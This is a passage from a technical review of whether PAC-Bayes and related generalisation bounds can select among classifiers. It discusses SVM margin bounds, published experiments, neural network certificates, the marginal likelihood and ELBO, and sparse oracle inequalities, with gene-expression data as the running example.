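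Drouin and colleagues attribute their success to the tightness of their bounds, and warn that bounds that are too loose will lead to poor model choices. If they are right, the microarray bounds of Shah and colleagues, five of which exceed the 50% error rate of a coin toss, would be poor guides for choosing a model.

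## The case that a loose bound can still rank models: support vector machines

Bounds that are far too high can still rank the candidate models correctly, which is an objection to Drouin and colleagues' warning about loose bounds.

A candidate's gap is its bound minus its true risk. If all candidates have the same gap, the one with the lowest bound also has the lowest risk. If the gaps differ by at most ε, the candidate with the lowest bound has a risk at most ε above the best candidate's. Its bound is no higher than the best candidate's, so its risk can be higher only by as much as its gap is smaller. This limit depends on how much the gaps differ, not on how large they are. For example, if the bounds exceed the true risks by 0.60 to 0.62, the selected classifier's risk is within 0.02 of the best, whereas if they exceed them by 0.01 to 0.10, it can be 0.09 above the best.

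Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011), in *Maximal Discrepancy Vs. Rademacher Complexity for Error Estimation*, take a similar position on two other kinds of bound, which they call "reliable, albeit not tight". They suggest a practical way to tighten these bounds and report that the tightened versions can be used successfully to choose between classifiers. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) takes the opposite view, that "a loose bound simply does not say anything about generalization". This is correct about what is guaranteed, since no PAC-Bayes theorem ensures that the gap between the bound and the true error is the same for every model, but a loose bound might still rank models well in practice.

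The bound is roughly the training error plus a penalty, so the gap between the bound and the true error is the penalty minus the amount by which the classifier overfits, R(Q) − r(Q). The penalty's logarithmic term in m and δ is the same for every candidate and does not affect the ranking, but the KL divergence differs between candidates. The gaps are therefore equal only if the divergence barely varies or if it rises and falls with overfitting.

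A bias shared by all models sometimes cancels out when they are compared. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that tuning every model on the test set raises all their scores almost uniformly, and only two models changed rank in its ranking experiment. A PAC-Bayes bound, however, penalises some candidates more than others.

### The margin bound for linear classifiers

Most of the early experiments used support vector machines. John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor derived the bound for them in 2002, and it applies to any linear classifier.

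The classifier predicts the sign of w·x for an example with features x, where w is the weight vector scaled to length one. The prior P is a standard normal distribution over weight vectors. The posterior Q is the same distribution centred at μw, a distance μ from the origin in the direction of w. A rule v drawn from Q is therefore μw plus standard normal noise in every direction.

The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at v is (‖v‖² − ‖v − μw‖²)/2, which simplifies to μ(v·w) − μ²/2. Under Q the average of v·w is μ, so

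KL(Q||P) = μ² − μ²/2 = μ²/2.

The empirical Gibbs risk also has an exact formula. Take a training example x with a label y of +1 or −1. Its normalised margin is γ = y(w·x)/‖x‖, the cosine of the angle between the example and the weight vector, multiplied by the label. It lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier errs. For the random rule v, the corresponding quantity y(v·x)/‖x‖ equals μγ plus a single standard normal variable, because only the noise along x matters. The rule errs if this sum is negative, which happens with probability T(μγ), where T(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a. Averaging over the training examples gives r(Q), and the bound becomes

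kl( average of T(μγ) || R(Q) ) ≤ ( μ²/2 + ln((m+1)/δ) ) / m.

This version has the older logarithmic term used in the 2006 and 2012 SVM studies. Because Q is symmetric around μw, its majority vote is the linear classifier w, so the SVM's risk is at most twice the bound on R(Q).

Suppose a classifier has a margin of 0.3 on each of 50 training examples, and take μ = 5 and δ = 0.05. A random rule errs on each example with probability T(1.5), or 0.067, and the divergence is 12.5 nats. The right-hand side is (12.5 + 6.9)/50, or 0.39, which gives a bound of 0.46. With 455 examples and the same margins, the bound is 0.17.

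The classifier does not depend on μ, so the researcher can try every value and keep the lowest bound without any correction. A larger μ makes the random rules agree more closely with w, but increases the divergence:

| μ | Empirical Gibbs risk | Divergence (nats) | Bound, 50 examples | Bound, 455 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 12.5 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

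With 50 examples the best μ is close to 5, and with 455 it is close to 8.

The bound also separates classifiers less clearly when the sample is small. A second classifier, with a margin of 0.4 on 90% of the examples and −0.1 on the 10% it gets wrong, has a training error ten percentage points higher than this one. With 455 examples and the best μ for each, the bound is 0.11 for this classifier and 0.20 for the second. With 50 examples, the bounds are 0.46 and 0.47, because a μ large enough to benefit from a perfect fit with modest margins adds too much to the bound when there are so few examples.

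The formula does not contain the number of features, which makes it attractive for gene data, but the number of features can affect the margins. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. If all m training examples were at right angles to each other, a linear classifier could fit any labelling with a margin of 1/√m on every example, which is 0.14 for 50 examples. With those margins the bound stays above 0.5 for every μ and every m, as it should, because margins that any labelling would produce are no evidence about the true labels. Real tissue samples have much in common and are not at right angles, but a perfect fit on thousands of genes does not by itself make this bound low.

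### The 2006 experiment

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2006) tested whether this bound could be used to choose an SVM's settings on four data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmarks. Wdbc, which covers breast-cancer cases, has 569 examples with 30 features. Image has 2,310 examples with 18 features, Waveform has 5,000 with 21, and Ringnorm has 7,400 with 20.

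Ambroladze and colleagues used SVMs with a Gaussian kernel. A kernel measures the similarity of two examples, which lets the SVM learn a linear classifier in a much larger feature space without computing the features in that space. With a Gaussian kernel, similarity falls with distance at a rate set by a width σ. A second setting, the penalty C, controls how much training errors count relative to a wide margin. They tried 15 values of each setting, from 0.02 to 1,000 for C and from √n/8 to 8√n for σ, where n is the number of input features.

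They randomly split each data set 50 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. On each split they trained an SVM for all 225 pairs of settings, computed the bounds from the training data, and measured the test error of the SVM with the lowest bound.

They then repeated the experiment with a data-dependent prior. They trained an SVM on a random part of the training set and centred the prior along its weight vector instead of at the origin. The divergence is then half the squared distance between the centres of the prior and posterior, which is small if the two SVMs' weight vectors point in similar directions. The final SVM may still be trained on the whole training set, but the bound must be computed on only the examples not used to set the prior. The best distance of the prior from the origin is unknown in advance, so they tried ten distances between 1 and 100 and added ln 10 to the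 divergence term to account for the choice.

The table gives the averages over the 50 splits, with half of each training set used for the learned prior. The bounds are for the Gibbs classifier, and the test errors are for the SVM.

| | Wdbc | Image | Waveform | Ringnorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Bound, prior at the origin | 0.334 | 0.254 | 0.198 | 0.212 |
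| Test error of the selected SVM | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| Bound, learned prior | 0.306 | 0.184 | 0.151 | 0.109 |
| Test error of the selected SVM | 0.072 | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| Test error, ten-fold cross-validation | 0.072 | 0.024 | 0.085 | 0.017 |

The Wdbc column is the best evidence here for the constant-gap argument. The bound was more than four times the test error, yet it selected SVMs as accurate as those from cross-validation. On Image, the bound was tighter, but the SVMs it selected made about 34 mistakes on the 462 test examples, compared with 11 for those from cross-validation. Tightness alone therefore does not explain how well the bound selected models.

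The results with a learned prior support the same conclusion. Learning the prior nearly halved the bound on Ringnorm and cut it by about a quarter on Waveform, but the test errors stayed the same. Selection clearly improved only on Image, where it remained well behind cross-validation. The prior's distance from the origin also mattered. When Ambroladze and colleagues fixed it at 1 and learned the direction from half the data, the bound on all four data sets was higher than with the prior at the origin, and the test error on Image rose to 0.100.

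Ambroladze and colleagues conclude that the bound is less accurate than ten-fold cross-validation for finding a model with low test error. They count Wdbc and Waveform as ties and note that the error bars overlap on Ringnorm. But those error bars are standard deviations across splits, and an average over 50 splits is considerably less uncertain, so the Ringnorm gap between 0.017 and 0.026 is probably real. Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020) describe the results more favourably in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*. They say the bound-selected SVM has a test error similar to that of the cross-validated one, which fits two of the four data sets.

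The bound's practical advantage was speed, because it requires training only one SVM for each pair of settings, or two with the learned prior, while ten-fold cross-validation requires ten.

Even the two ties may have had little to do with the bound. If most of the 225 SVMs had about the same test error, any method of selection would have done well. The 2006 paper doesn't show whether they did, because it gives test errors only for the selected SVMs. *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) plots the bound and the test error for Waveform at one kernel width, with C running from 0.01 to 10,000. The test error rises only slightly with C while the bound rises steeply, so the gap between them is far from constant. This did little harm because almost any C would have worked.

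The 2012 study also tested a new classifier, the prior SVM, which replaces the usual preference for a wide margin with a penalty for moving away from the learned prior. With settings chosen by the bound, its test errors were close to those of a cross-validated SVM on four of five data sets. On the fifth, a spam-filtering task, its error was 0.082, compared with 0.067 for the cross-validated SVM. Because the classifier and the selection method changed together, these results do not isolate the effect of the selection method. In the paper's introduction, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues write that cross-validation "has proved to be more reliable in most experiments".

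### Fifteen kernel widths

Changing C gives a different posterior under the same prior, so it needs no correction. The prior is a Gaussian over weight vectors in the kernel's feature space, centred at the origin, and a new kernel width changes the classifier each weight vector defines. The 15 widths therefore amount to 15 priors, and a valid guarantee for the lowest bound needs an extra ln 15, or 2.7 nats, in the numerator.

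Ambroladze and colleagues do not mention this penalty, although they do include one for the ten distances of the learned prior. In the worked example with μ = 5, the penalty raises the bound only from 0.17 to 0.18 with 455 training examples, as in Wdbc. With 50 examples, it raises the bound from 0.46 to 0.50, the error rate of a coin toss. The ranking would barely change in either case.

The sizes of the data sets are a bigger obstacle to applying these results to gene expression. The data sets have 18 to 30 features, and even Wdbc has 15 training examples for each feature. A study with 60 tissues and 5,000 genes has 83 features for each example. The Gaussian kernel maps the examples into an infinite-dimensional space, so the experiment shows that the bound can work in high dimensions in principle. But each data set has hundreds or thousands of examples, which vary in at most 30 directions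 before the mapping. The calculation above showed that with 50 examples, even two quite different classifiers can have almost the same bound.

### Minimising the bound directly

If the lowest bound marks the best classifier, an algorithm should be able to minimise the bound directly instead of choosing among 225 SVMs. *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2009) tried this with three algorithms, all using the Gaussian prior and posterior described above.

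The first algorithm puts the prior at the origin and minimises the PAC-Bayes-kl bound by gradient descent. The second learns a prior from half of the training data and minimises the bound on the other half. The third also puts the prior at the origin, but minimises C·m·r(Q) + KL(Q||P) and chooses C by ten-fold cross-validation. This objective is close to that of an SVM, but it uses the Gibbs risk instead of the SVM's measure of training error.

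With the prior at the origin, the bound-minimising and cross-validated algorithms differ mainly in how much weight they give to training errors. The gradient of the kl bound implies that C equals the logarithm of B(1−r)/(r(1−B)), where B is the bound and r is the empirical risk. In the worked example with 50 examples and μ = 5, this is about 2.5, so one training error counts as much as 2.5 nats of divergence. Cross-validation instead chooses C by comparing errors on held-out data.

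Germain and colleagues compared the algorithms on 19 data sets, six of which are shown in the table. The linear classifier used decision stumps as features. The MNIST tasks, in which the classifier tells two handwritten digits apart, have more features than training examples.

| Data set | Training examples | Features | Bound, bound-minimising | Bound, cross-validated | Test error, bound-minimising | Test error, cross-validated |
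|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 150 | 13 | 0.461 | 0.473 | 0.170 | 0.184 |
| Sonar | 104 | 60 | 0.579 | 0.622 | 0.269 | 0.125 |
| MNIST, 0 or 8 | 500 | 784 | 0.191 | 0.262 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 500 | 784 | 0.184 | 0.233 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| MNIST, 1 or 8 | 500 | 784 | 0.247 | 0.305 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| MNIST, 2 or 3 | 500 | 784 | 0.264 | 0.356 | 0.046 | 0.034 |

The bound-minimising classifier had the lower bound on 18 of the 19 data sets and tied on the other. But the cross-validated classifier made fewer test errors on 16, more on two and the same number on one. Only three of these differences were statistically significant by the strict test that Germain and colleagues used, but all three favoured cross-validation. Someone who picked the classifier with the lower bound would usually have picked the less accurate one. This suggests that the bound with a prior at the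 origin penalises complexity too heavily.

They also ran the algorithms with a Gaussian kernel, and this time they accounted for the choice among 15 widths by replacing δ with δ/15. The most striking failure was on a data set of tic-tac-toe positions. The bound-minimising classifier had a bound of 0.426 and a test error of 0.365, while a cross-validated SVM had a bound of 0.555 and a test error of 0.081.

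With stumps, the classifier with the learned prior made fewer test errors than the one with the prior at the origin on 14 of the 19 data sets, and Germain and colleagues judged it competitive with AdaBoost. Using half the data to learn a good prior therefore usually worked better than using all of it for the posterior. The benefit was clearest on Sonar, which has 104 training examples and where the test error fell from 0.269 to 0.173, although cross-validation with the prior at the origin did better still on that data set.

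Some later researchers use a penalty suggested by a bound but set its weight by other means. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) bounds a model's test error by its cross-validation error plus a term for instability, which is how much the model changes when the training data change. Because this bound may be conservative, the method compares different weights for the instability penalty on held-out data. Cherian and colleagues let the user set the weight of their PAC-Bayes penalty.

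### Six hundred neural networks

The most favourable ranking experiment comes from deep learning. In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) trained more than 600 convolutional networks on a tenth of the MNIST training images, about 6,000 digits. They varied six settings: the width of the prior, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum used to train the prior and the posterior. For each network, they plotted the PAC-Bayes-kl bound against its test error.

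The plots show a clear positive correlation between the bound and the test error of the Gibbs classifier, and a weaker one for the deterministic network at the centre of the posterior. The points scatter less where the bounds are low, which is where selection takes place. A second experiment, on fully connected networks with different numbers of layers and neurons, showed a roughly linear trend. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore tuned all their later PAC-Bayes networks by the bound, without a validation set.

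In the 600-network experiment, however, the priors were learned from part of the data, so the bound behaves much like a test on held-out examples. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) point out in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that such bounds usually match the result of training on the prior's share of the data and testing on the rest. The posterior hardly moves from the prior, so nearly all the learning takes place in the prior.

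The main MNIST results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which use the full training set, fit this description. The table compares four training objectives for the convolutional network and gives the errors of the Gibbs classifier. Three of the objectives derive from PAC-Bayes bounds. The fourth, Bayes by Backprop, comes from Bayesian learning and gives less weight to the divergence.

| Objective | Bound, untrained prior | Test error | Bound, learned prior | Test error |
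|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.217 | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Lambda | 0.220 | 0.040 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Classic | 0.228 | 0.087 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.365 | 0.015 | 0.054 | 0.010 |

With the learned prior and the quadratic objective, the network at the centre of the prior had a test error of 0.0104, and the Gibbs classifier had the same error after the posterior was trained. The divergence was only about 0.0001 nats per example. Ranking models by this bound is in effect ranking them by their errors on the examples not used to learn the prior. There are thousands of these examples even when the training set is a tenth of MNIST.

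With the untrained prior, the divergence matters and the bound no longer ranks the objectives correctly. The objective with by far the highest bound had the lowest test error, and the fully connected network showed the same pattern. This comparison covers only four objectives, far fewer than the 600 runs, and the bound was used to tune each objective's settings, but the result agrees with the 2009 results for linear classifiers. The gap between the bound and the test error ranged from 0.14 to 0.35, so it was not roughly constant.

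Other comparisons of neural networks have been more favourable. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites a 2020 study by Jiang and colleagues as showing that PAC-Bayes bounds correlate highly with generalisation performance. However, a bound can correlate highly with performance over a wide range of networks and still misrank the best few. In the 2006 experiment, for example, a bound could have ruled out the worst settings for Image without selecting the SVMs with an error of 0.024.

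Learned priors may have a particular advantage when data are scarce. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) removed at least 75% of the training data from four data sets and found that PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained with learned priors were clearly tighter than test-set bounds for ordinary networks. This is evidence about certifying a network's error, but it provides little evidence about whether the bounds rank candidate models correctly.

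### Other bounds on gene-expression data

The constant-gap argument does not require a PAC-Bayes bound, and researchers at the University of Genoa have tested it with other bounds on small-sample, high-dimensional data. Their bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a learner can fit random labels on the same examples, and maximal discrepancy, which measures how far its error rates on two halves of the sample can differ. The researchers call these methods "in-sample" because all the data is used for training.

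Oneto, Anguita and colleagues (2012), in *Rademacher Complexity and Structural Risk Minimization*, used both measures to choose SVMs for human gene-expression data. The selected classifiers outperformed those chosen by other leading in-sample and out-of-sample methods. Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2012), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Model Selection and Error Estimation*, report that their in-sample approach can outperform cross-validation, leave-one-out and the bootstrap when there are few samples relative to the number of dimensions, as in microarray data.

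These are the most encouraging results for selection by a bound with 60 tissues and thousands of genes. They do not carry over directly to the Gaussian margin bound, because it measures complexity differently. A Rademacher penalty depends on how easily the learner can fit noise on the actual tissues, so it accounts for genes that rise and fall together. The margin bound uses the distance from a prior, which contains no information about the tissues unless it is learned from data.

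## The Bayesian case: the lowest bound and the highest marginal likelihood

Bayesian statisticians also choose models by weighing fit to the data against distance from a prior. Their criterion is the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. Here a model is a prior P over rules, and each rule assigns a probability to every label instead of predicting just one. If L(h) is the probability that rule h assigns to all m observed labels together, the marginal likelihood Z is the average of L(h) over P.

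If all the models are equally probable beforehand, the one with the highest Z is the most probable given the data. Choosing by Z also favours simpler models, because the probabilities that a model gives to all possible sets of labels add up to one, so a model flexible enough to produce many of them cannot give much to any single one. Like a PAC-Bayes bound, Z requires no held-out data. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* reports that maximising Z is now the standard way to set the kernel of a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, and works much better for this purpose than ordinary cross-validation.

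### One gene against five

Suppose we compare two models on 40 tissues, half of them tumours, with each gene recorded only as high or low. The first model uses one gene. At each of the gene's two levels, the probability of a tumour is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the prior makes the two values equally likely. The second model uses that gene and four others, and has a separate tumour probability for each of the 32 combinations of levels, with the same two possible values.

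Suppose the first gene is high in 20 tissues, of which 17 are tumours, and low in the other 20, of which 17 are healthy. The one-gene model's marginal likelihood for the first group is half of 0.9¹⁷ × 0.1³, plus a negligible amount from the wrong value. Multiplying the results for the two groups gives ln Z = −18.8.

Suppose that, in the five-gene model, eight combinations each occur in two tissues with matching labels, and the other 24 each occur in one tissue. The table can then classify all 40 tissues correctly, whereas the best one-gene rule makes six errors. But the five-gene model's ln Z is −23.8, so the single-gene model's marginal likelihood is about 150 times higher.

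### Why the two criteria agree

Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) showed in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* that a PAC-Bayes bound can lead to the same choice. They replaced the count of errors with the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a rule gives to the correct label. In the example, the log loss is 0.105 nats when the rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 nats when it gives 0.1. If r(h) now stands for the average log loss on the training data, then L(h) = e^(−m·r(h)).

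They started from a bound by Olivier Catoni, which for a given sample is lowest for the posterior that minimises

m·r(Q) + KL(Q||P).

The minimiser Q* is a Gibbs distribution, which gives h the weight P(h)·e^(−m·r(h))/Z. With log loss, this is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the marginal likelihood, so it is exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms gives

ln(Q*(h)/P(h)) = −m·r(h) − ln Z.

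The average of the left-hand side over Q* is the KL divergence, so

m·r(Q*) + KL(Q*||P) = −ln Z.

The trade-off between fit and complexity in the bound is therefore already contained in the marginal likelihood. In the example it works out as follows, in nats:

| PAC-Bayes term | Bayesian term | One gene | Five genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training log loss | Data fit | 17.4 | 9.9 |
| KL divergence | Occam penalty | 1.4 | 13.9 |
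| Sum | −ln Z | 18.8 | 23.8 |

When every loss lies between a and b, Catoni's bound on the expected log loss of a new example becomes

R(Q*) ≤ a + (b−a)/(1−e^(a−b)) · [1 − e^a·(Zδ)^(1/m)].

A higher Z always lowers the right-hand side. Comparing K models replaces δ with δ/K for every model, so their order doesn't change. With a uniform prior over models, the model with the lowest bound therefore also has the highest marginal likelihood. For the two gene models, with δ = 0.05 shared between them, the bounds are 1.01 and 1.19 nats per tissue. Both are uninformative, since giving every label a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.69, but they put the models in the same order as the marginal likelihood.

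Germain and colleagues illustrated the result with polynomials of degree one to seven, fitted to 15 noisy points from a sine curve. The KL term rose with every degree, while the fit improved sharply from degree two to three and only slightly after that. The marginal likelihood was highest at degree three, and the loss on 1,000 test points tended to rise beyond degree four.

The agreement is exact because Catoni's bound, in this form, gives a nat of training loss and a nat of divergence equal weight. In the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, their relative weight changes with the training loss, so it can rank the same models differently.

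### Averaging over models

A Bayesian can keep all K models and weight each by its marginal likelihood Z, instead of picking one. Picking the model with the largest Z gives a complexity-adjusted loss of −ln(largest Z) + ln K. Averaging gives −ln(sum of the Zs) + ln K, which is never higher because the sum includes the largest Z.

The gain from averaging depends on how many models have weights close to the highest. With the two gene models it is only 0.007 nats, because the single gene has nearly all the weight. Suppose instead that each of 5,000 genes defines a one-gene model, and that 50 genes that rise and fall together fit equally well while the rest fit badly. The penalty for picking one is ln 5,000, or 8.5 nats, and the penalty for averaging over the 50 is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Averaging avoids part of the excessive penalty that the gene-expression bounds imposed for correlated genes,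 but it gives up the cheap laboratory test that needs only one gene.

The guarantee covers a rule drawn at random from the posterior. Because log loss is convex, averaging the rules' probabilities gives a prediction whose loss is no higher than the rules' average loss. The guarantee therefore also holds for the averaged prediction, without the factor of two needed for the majority vote in classification.

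### Unbounded loss and classification error

The gene models never give a label a probability below 0.1, which caps the log loss. Most probabilistic models have no such cap, and a single confident mistake can be arbitrarily expensive. Germain and colleagues therefore proved a second bound for "sub-gamma" losses, whose large values are rare enough to satisfy a limit set by a variance factor s² and a scale c below one:

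R(Q*) ≤ s²/(2(1−c)) − ln(Zδ)/m.

The first term does not shrink as the sample grows. It does not affect the ranking if all models share the same s² and c, but in the paper's linear regression example the required s² grows with the number of features and depends on the unknown true weights. If each model has its own s², the model with the highest evidence may not have the lowest bound. A third bound converges to the true loss, but the Bayesian posterior does not minimise it. In a simulation, this bound gave good guarantees only with about 100,000 examples or more.

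Researchers who label tissues usually judge a model by how many errors it makes. With two classes, every error adds at least 0.69 nats of log loss, so a very low log loss ensures few errors, but the model with the lower log loss does not always make fewer errors. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) studies a rule that minimises m·H(r(Q)) + λ·KL(Q||P), where r(Q) is again the fraction of errors and H is the binary entropy. At λ = 1, the rule gives a Bayesian posterior with the rate of label noise estimated from the data.

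Zhu and colleagues proved that if no classifier is perfect, this posterior can keep overfitting however large the sample becomes. When a posterior close to the prior achieves an error rate of 10%, the rule's error can settle at 28% in the worst case. When such a posterior achieves 20%, the rule's error can settle at 39%. Letting λ grow with the sample size, ideally at a rate of about √m, fixes this. Zhu and colleagues thus call for a heavier complexity penalty, whereas the 2009 experiments with linear classifiers suggested that the bound's penalty was already too heavy. The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst case in very large samples, and the experiments used ordinary data sets of modest size.

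### The prior and the trained model

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Sanae Lotfi and colleagues) objects that the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicted the training data. Someone choosing a classifier wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

In the gene example, for instance, suppose the one-gene model does not specify the gene in advance and its prior covers all 5,000 genes equally. If no other gene fits nearly as well, the posterior concentrates on the same gene as before, and the trained model makes almost the same predictions. But −ln Z rises by 8.5 nats to 27.3, so the five-gene table, at 23.8, now has the higher evidence, even though three quarters of its entries are each based on a single tissue.

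The 8.5-nat penalty reflects a real risk that a gene separates the classes by chance. If 5,000 genes were independent of each other and of the disease, and each were split at its median, at least one would separate the classes this well in about one study in ten. The penalty is a reasonable measure of doubt about whether the gene's association with the disease is real. But it gives a doubtful ranking of the trained models when used to compare this one with a model whose five genes were named in advance.

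The marginal likelihood is also the product of the probabilities a model gives each example after learning from the ones before it. The first few predictions come from a model that has barely been trained, yet they count as much as the last. In the five-gene table, 32 of the 40 tissues are the first with their combination of levels, so the model can only give each of their labels a probability of 0.5. With a diffuse prior over 5,000 genes, most of the 8.5-nat loss comes before the data have identified the right gene.

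Lotfi and colleagues tested this on curves built from sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the lowest three. From about 50 training points onwards, the larger model predicted new points better, but the smaller one had the higher marginal likelihood up to 296 points. A third model had all nine frequencies and a prior under which the higher ones were likely to be weaker. It made nearly the same predictions as the first model but had a far higher marginal likelihood, so the first model's low marginal likelihood came from its prior and did not indicate poor predictions. The marginal likelihood did identify the better predictor when there were very few training points or very many.

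In a comparison of 25 neural networks for image classification, the marginal likelihood correlated positively with accuracy when the prior was narrow and negatively when it was wide, although the prior's width hardly changed the accuracy. This result is harder to interpret than the one with curves because the marginal likelihood of the networks had to be approximated.

Their partial remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later predictions. This amounts to using a data-dependent prior. When it scored only the last 15 of 100 points from the curves, it clearly favoured the nine-frequency model. It also chose better settings for Gaussian processes with neural-network kernels when training data were scarce, but this advantage disappeared as the data grew. It can still overfit if researchers use it to tune many settings.

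Catoni's bound is a function of the marginal likelihood, so the objection to diffuse priors also applies to the bound. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the link with PAC-Bayes does not justify selecting models by marginal likelihood.

### Replies to the critique

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) replies that a high marginal likelihood still guarantees good performance on new data, through the theorem of Germain and colleagues, and calls the debate "far from concluded". *Hyperparameter Optimization through Neural Network Partitioning* (2023) cites the same theorem as a reason to choose hyperparameters by marginal likelihood. The guarantee holds for models fixed in advance, or for a finite list with the ln K correction, but it only bounds the error from above, so it does not show which model predicts better.

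Another reply is that the evidence is itself a form of cross-validation. Fong and Holmes proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to cross-validation with log loss, averaged over every possible number of held-out examples and every way of choosing them. With 60 tissues, half of the weight therefore falls on models trained on fewer than 30. Leave-one-out cross-validation scores only models trained on 59, which are closer to the model that the researchers will use.

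Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, accepts much of the critique but argues that the conditional version can fail for the same reason. A model may predict badly because its prior conflicts with the data, which matters less as data accumulate, or because none of its rules is close to the truth, which more data will not fix. If the model with the better prior has the worse rules, any score that averages over part of the learning process can wrongly favour it in a small sample. The longer version in ICLR Blogposts finds that a criterion close to leave-one-out cross-validation is often more reliable, but that every criterion it considers can fail even in a simple linear regression.

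### When the posterior is approximate

Exact marginal likelihoods are rarely available for large models, so researchers often maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), −m·r(Q) − KL(Q||P), over a convenient family of distributions Q, such as Gaussians with independent weights. This is the PAC-Bayes objective above with its sign reversed. The ELBO is lower than ln Z by KL(Q||Q*), the divergence of the restricted posterior from the true one. If this gap differs between models, the ELBO can rank them differently from the marginal likelihood.

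*Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes, 2026) worked out the effect for Bayesian linear regression, where the exact evidence is available for comparison. Posteriors that treat the weights as independent lead to settings that attribute too much of the data to noise, so the model underfits. Posteriors that vary in only a few directions have the opposite effect, and the model overfits. Both errors appeared in an example with 20 data points and about a thousand features. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (2025) also found underfitting in large models and proposed giving the data more weight in the objective. The modified objective matched or improved on the accuracy of grid searches and took less than three hours, compared with more than 88 for the grid searches.

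The Gaussian margin bound for support vector machines restricts its posterior even more, to a Gaussian with the same width as the prior in every direction. Some of its penalty may therefore come from the shape of that Gaussian and have little to do with how well the classifier predicts.

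## The case for using the theory to design methods, not to score them

Statisticians often use PAC-Bayes theory without computing a bound for any data set. They want to know which priors and penalties let a method learn from few examples when only a few features matter, and they set the constants by other means. They don't intend the formula to produce a usable number, so they wouldn't consider a bound of 0.9 on 60 tissues a failure.

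### Empirical bounds and oracle inequalities

Most of the bounds discussed so far are empirical, which means that researchers can compute them from the data and the prior. An oracle inequality instead compares a method with the best classifier in some class, whose risk is R*. It typically has the form

R(Q) ≤ R* + constant × (complexity of the best classifier) / m.

Nobody can compute the right-hand side, because R* and the complexity of the best classifier are both unknown. The inequality is useful because it shows how fast the risk approaches R* as the sample grows, and how much each extra relevant feature slows this down.

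In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, Catoni (2007) derives both empirical bounds and oracle inequalities. Empirical bounds serve "to build, compare and select estimators", while oracle inequalities show how fast the estimators converge. In Catoni's numerical examples with 1,000 training examples, an empirical bound limits the average risk to 0.26 when the average training error is 0.2 and the divergence is 10 nats. An oracle inequality gives 0.37 when the best risk in the class is 0.2 and the class has a dimension of 10, roughly its number of free parameters. With 60 examples and a dimension of only 2, the same inequality gives 0.60.

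Catoni also notes that people often keep the form of a theoretical inequality but replace its constants with smaller ones that work better. Shah and colleagues did this for their gene-expression classifiers, taking the margin penalty from the KL divergence and choosing its weight by cross-validation.

### A prior for sparse classifiers

*High-dimensional sparse classification using exponential weighting with empirical hinge loss* (Mai, 2023) applies this approach to linear classifiers on data with more features than examples. The goal is a method that performs about as well as if the number of relevant features were known in advance.

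The prior gives each weight β a density proportional to 1/(τ² + β²)², a rescaled Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and standard deviation τ. When τ is very small, nearly all the weights are close to zero, but the density falls off slowly enough that a few can be large. The penalty for moving one weight by 10 standard deviations is 50 nats under a Gaussian prior and about 8 under this one. For 100 standard deviations, it is 5,000 nats under the Gaussian prior and about 18 under this one.

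The method measures training error with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·score), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and the score is the weighted sum of the features. The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. It is never smaller than the number of errors, and it is convex, which makes it much easier to work with. If r_h(β) is the average hinge loss of the weight vector β on the training data, the posterior is

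Q(β) proportional to P(β)·exp(−λ·r_h(β)).

Statisticians call this exponential weighting. It is a Gibbs distribution, like McAllester's optimal posterior, and λ controls how much the data shift it from the prior.

Suppose the best linear classifier uses s features. Setting λ = √(m ln(mn)) and τ = 1/(m√n), Mai proves that with high probability

R(Q) ≤ 2R* + c·s·√(ln(m√n/s)/m) + a smaller term.

Under a further "low-noise" condition and with λ proportional to m, the risk falls faster. With probability at least 1−2δ,

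R(Q) ≤ 2.5R* + c′·(s·ln(m√n/s) + ln(1/δ))/m.

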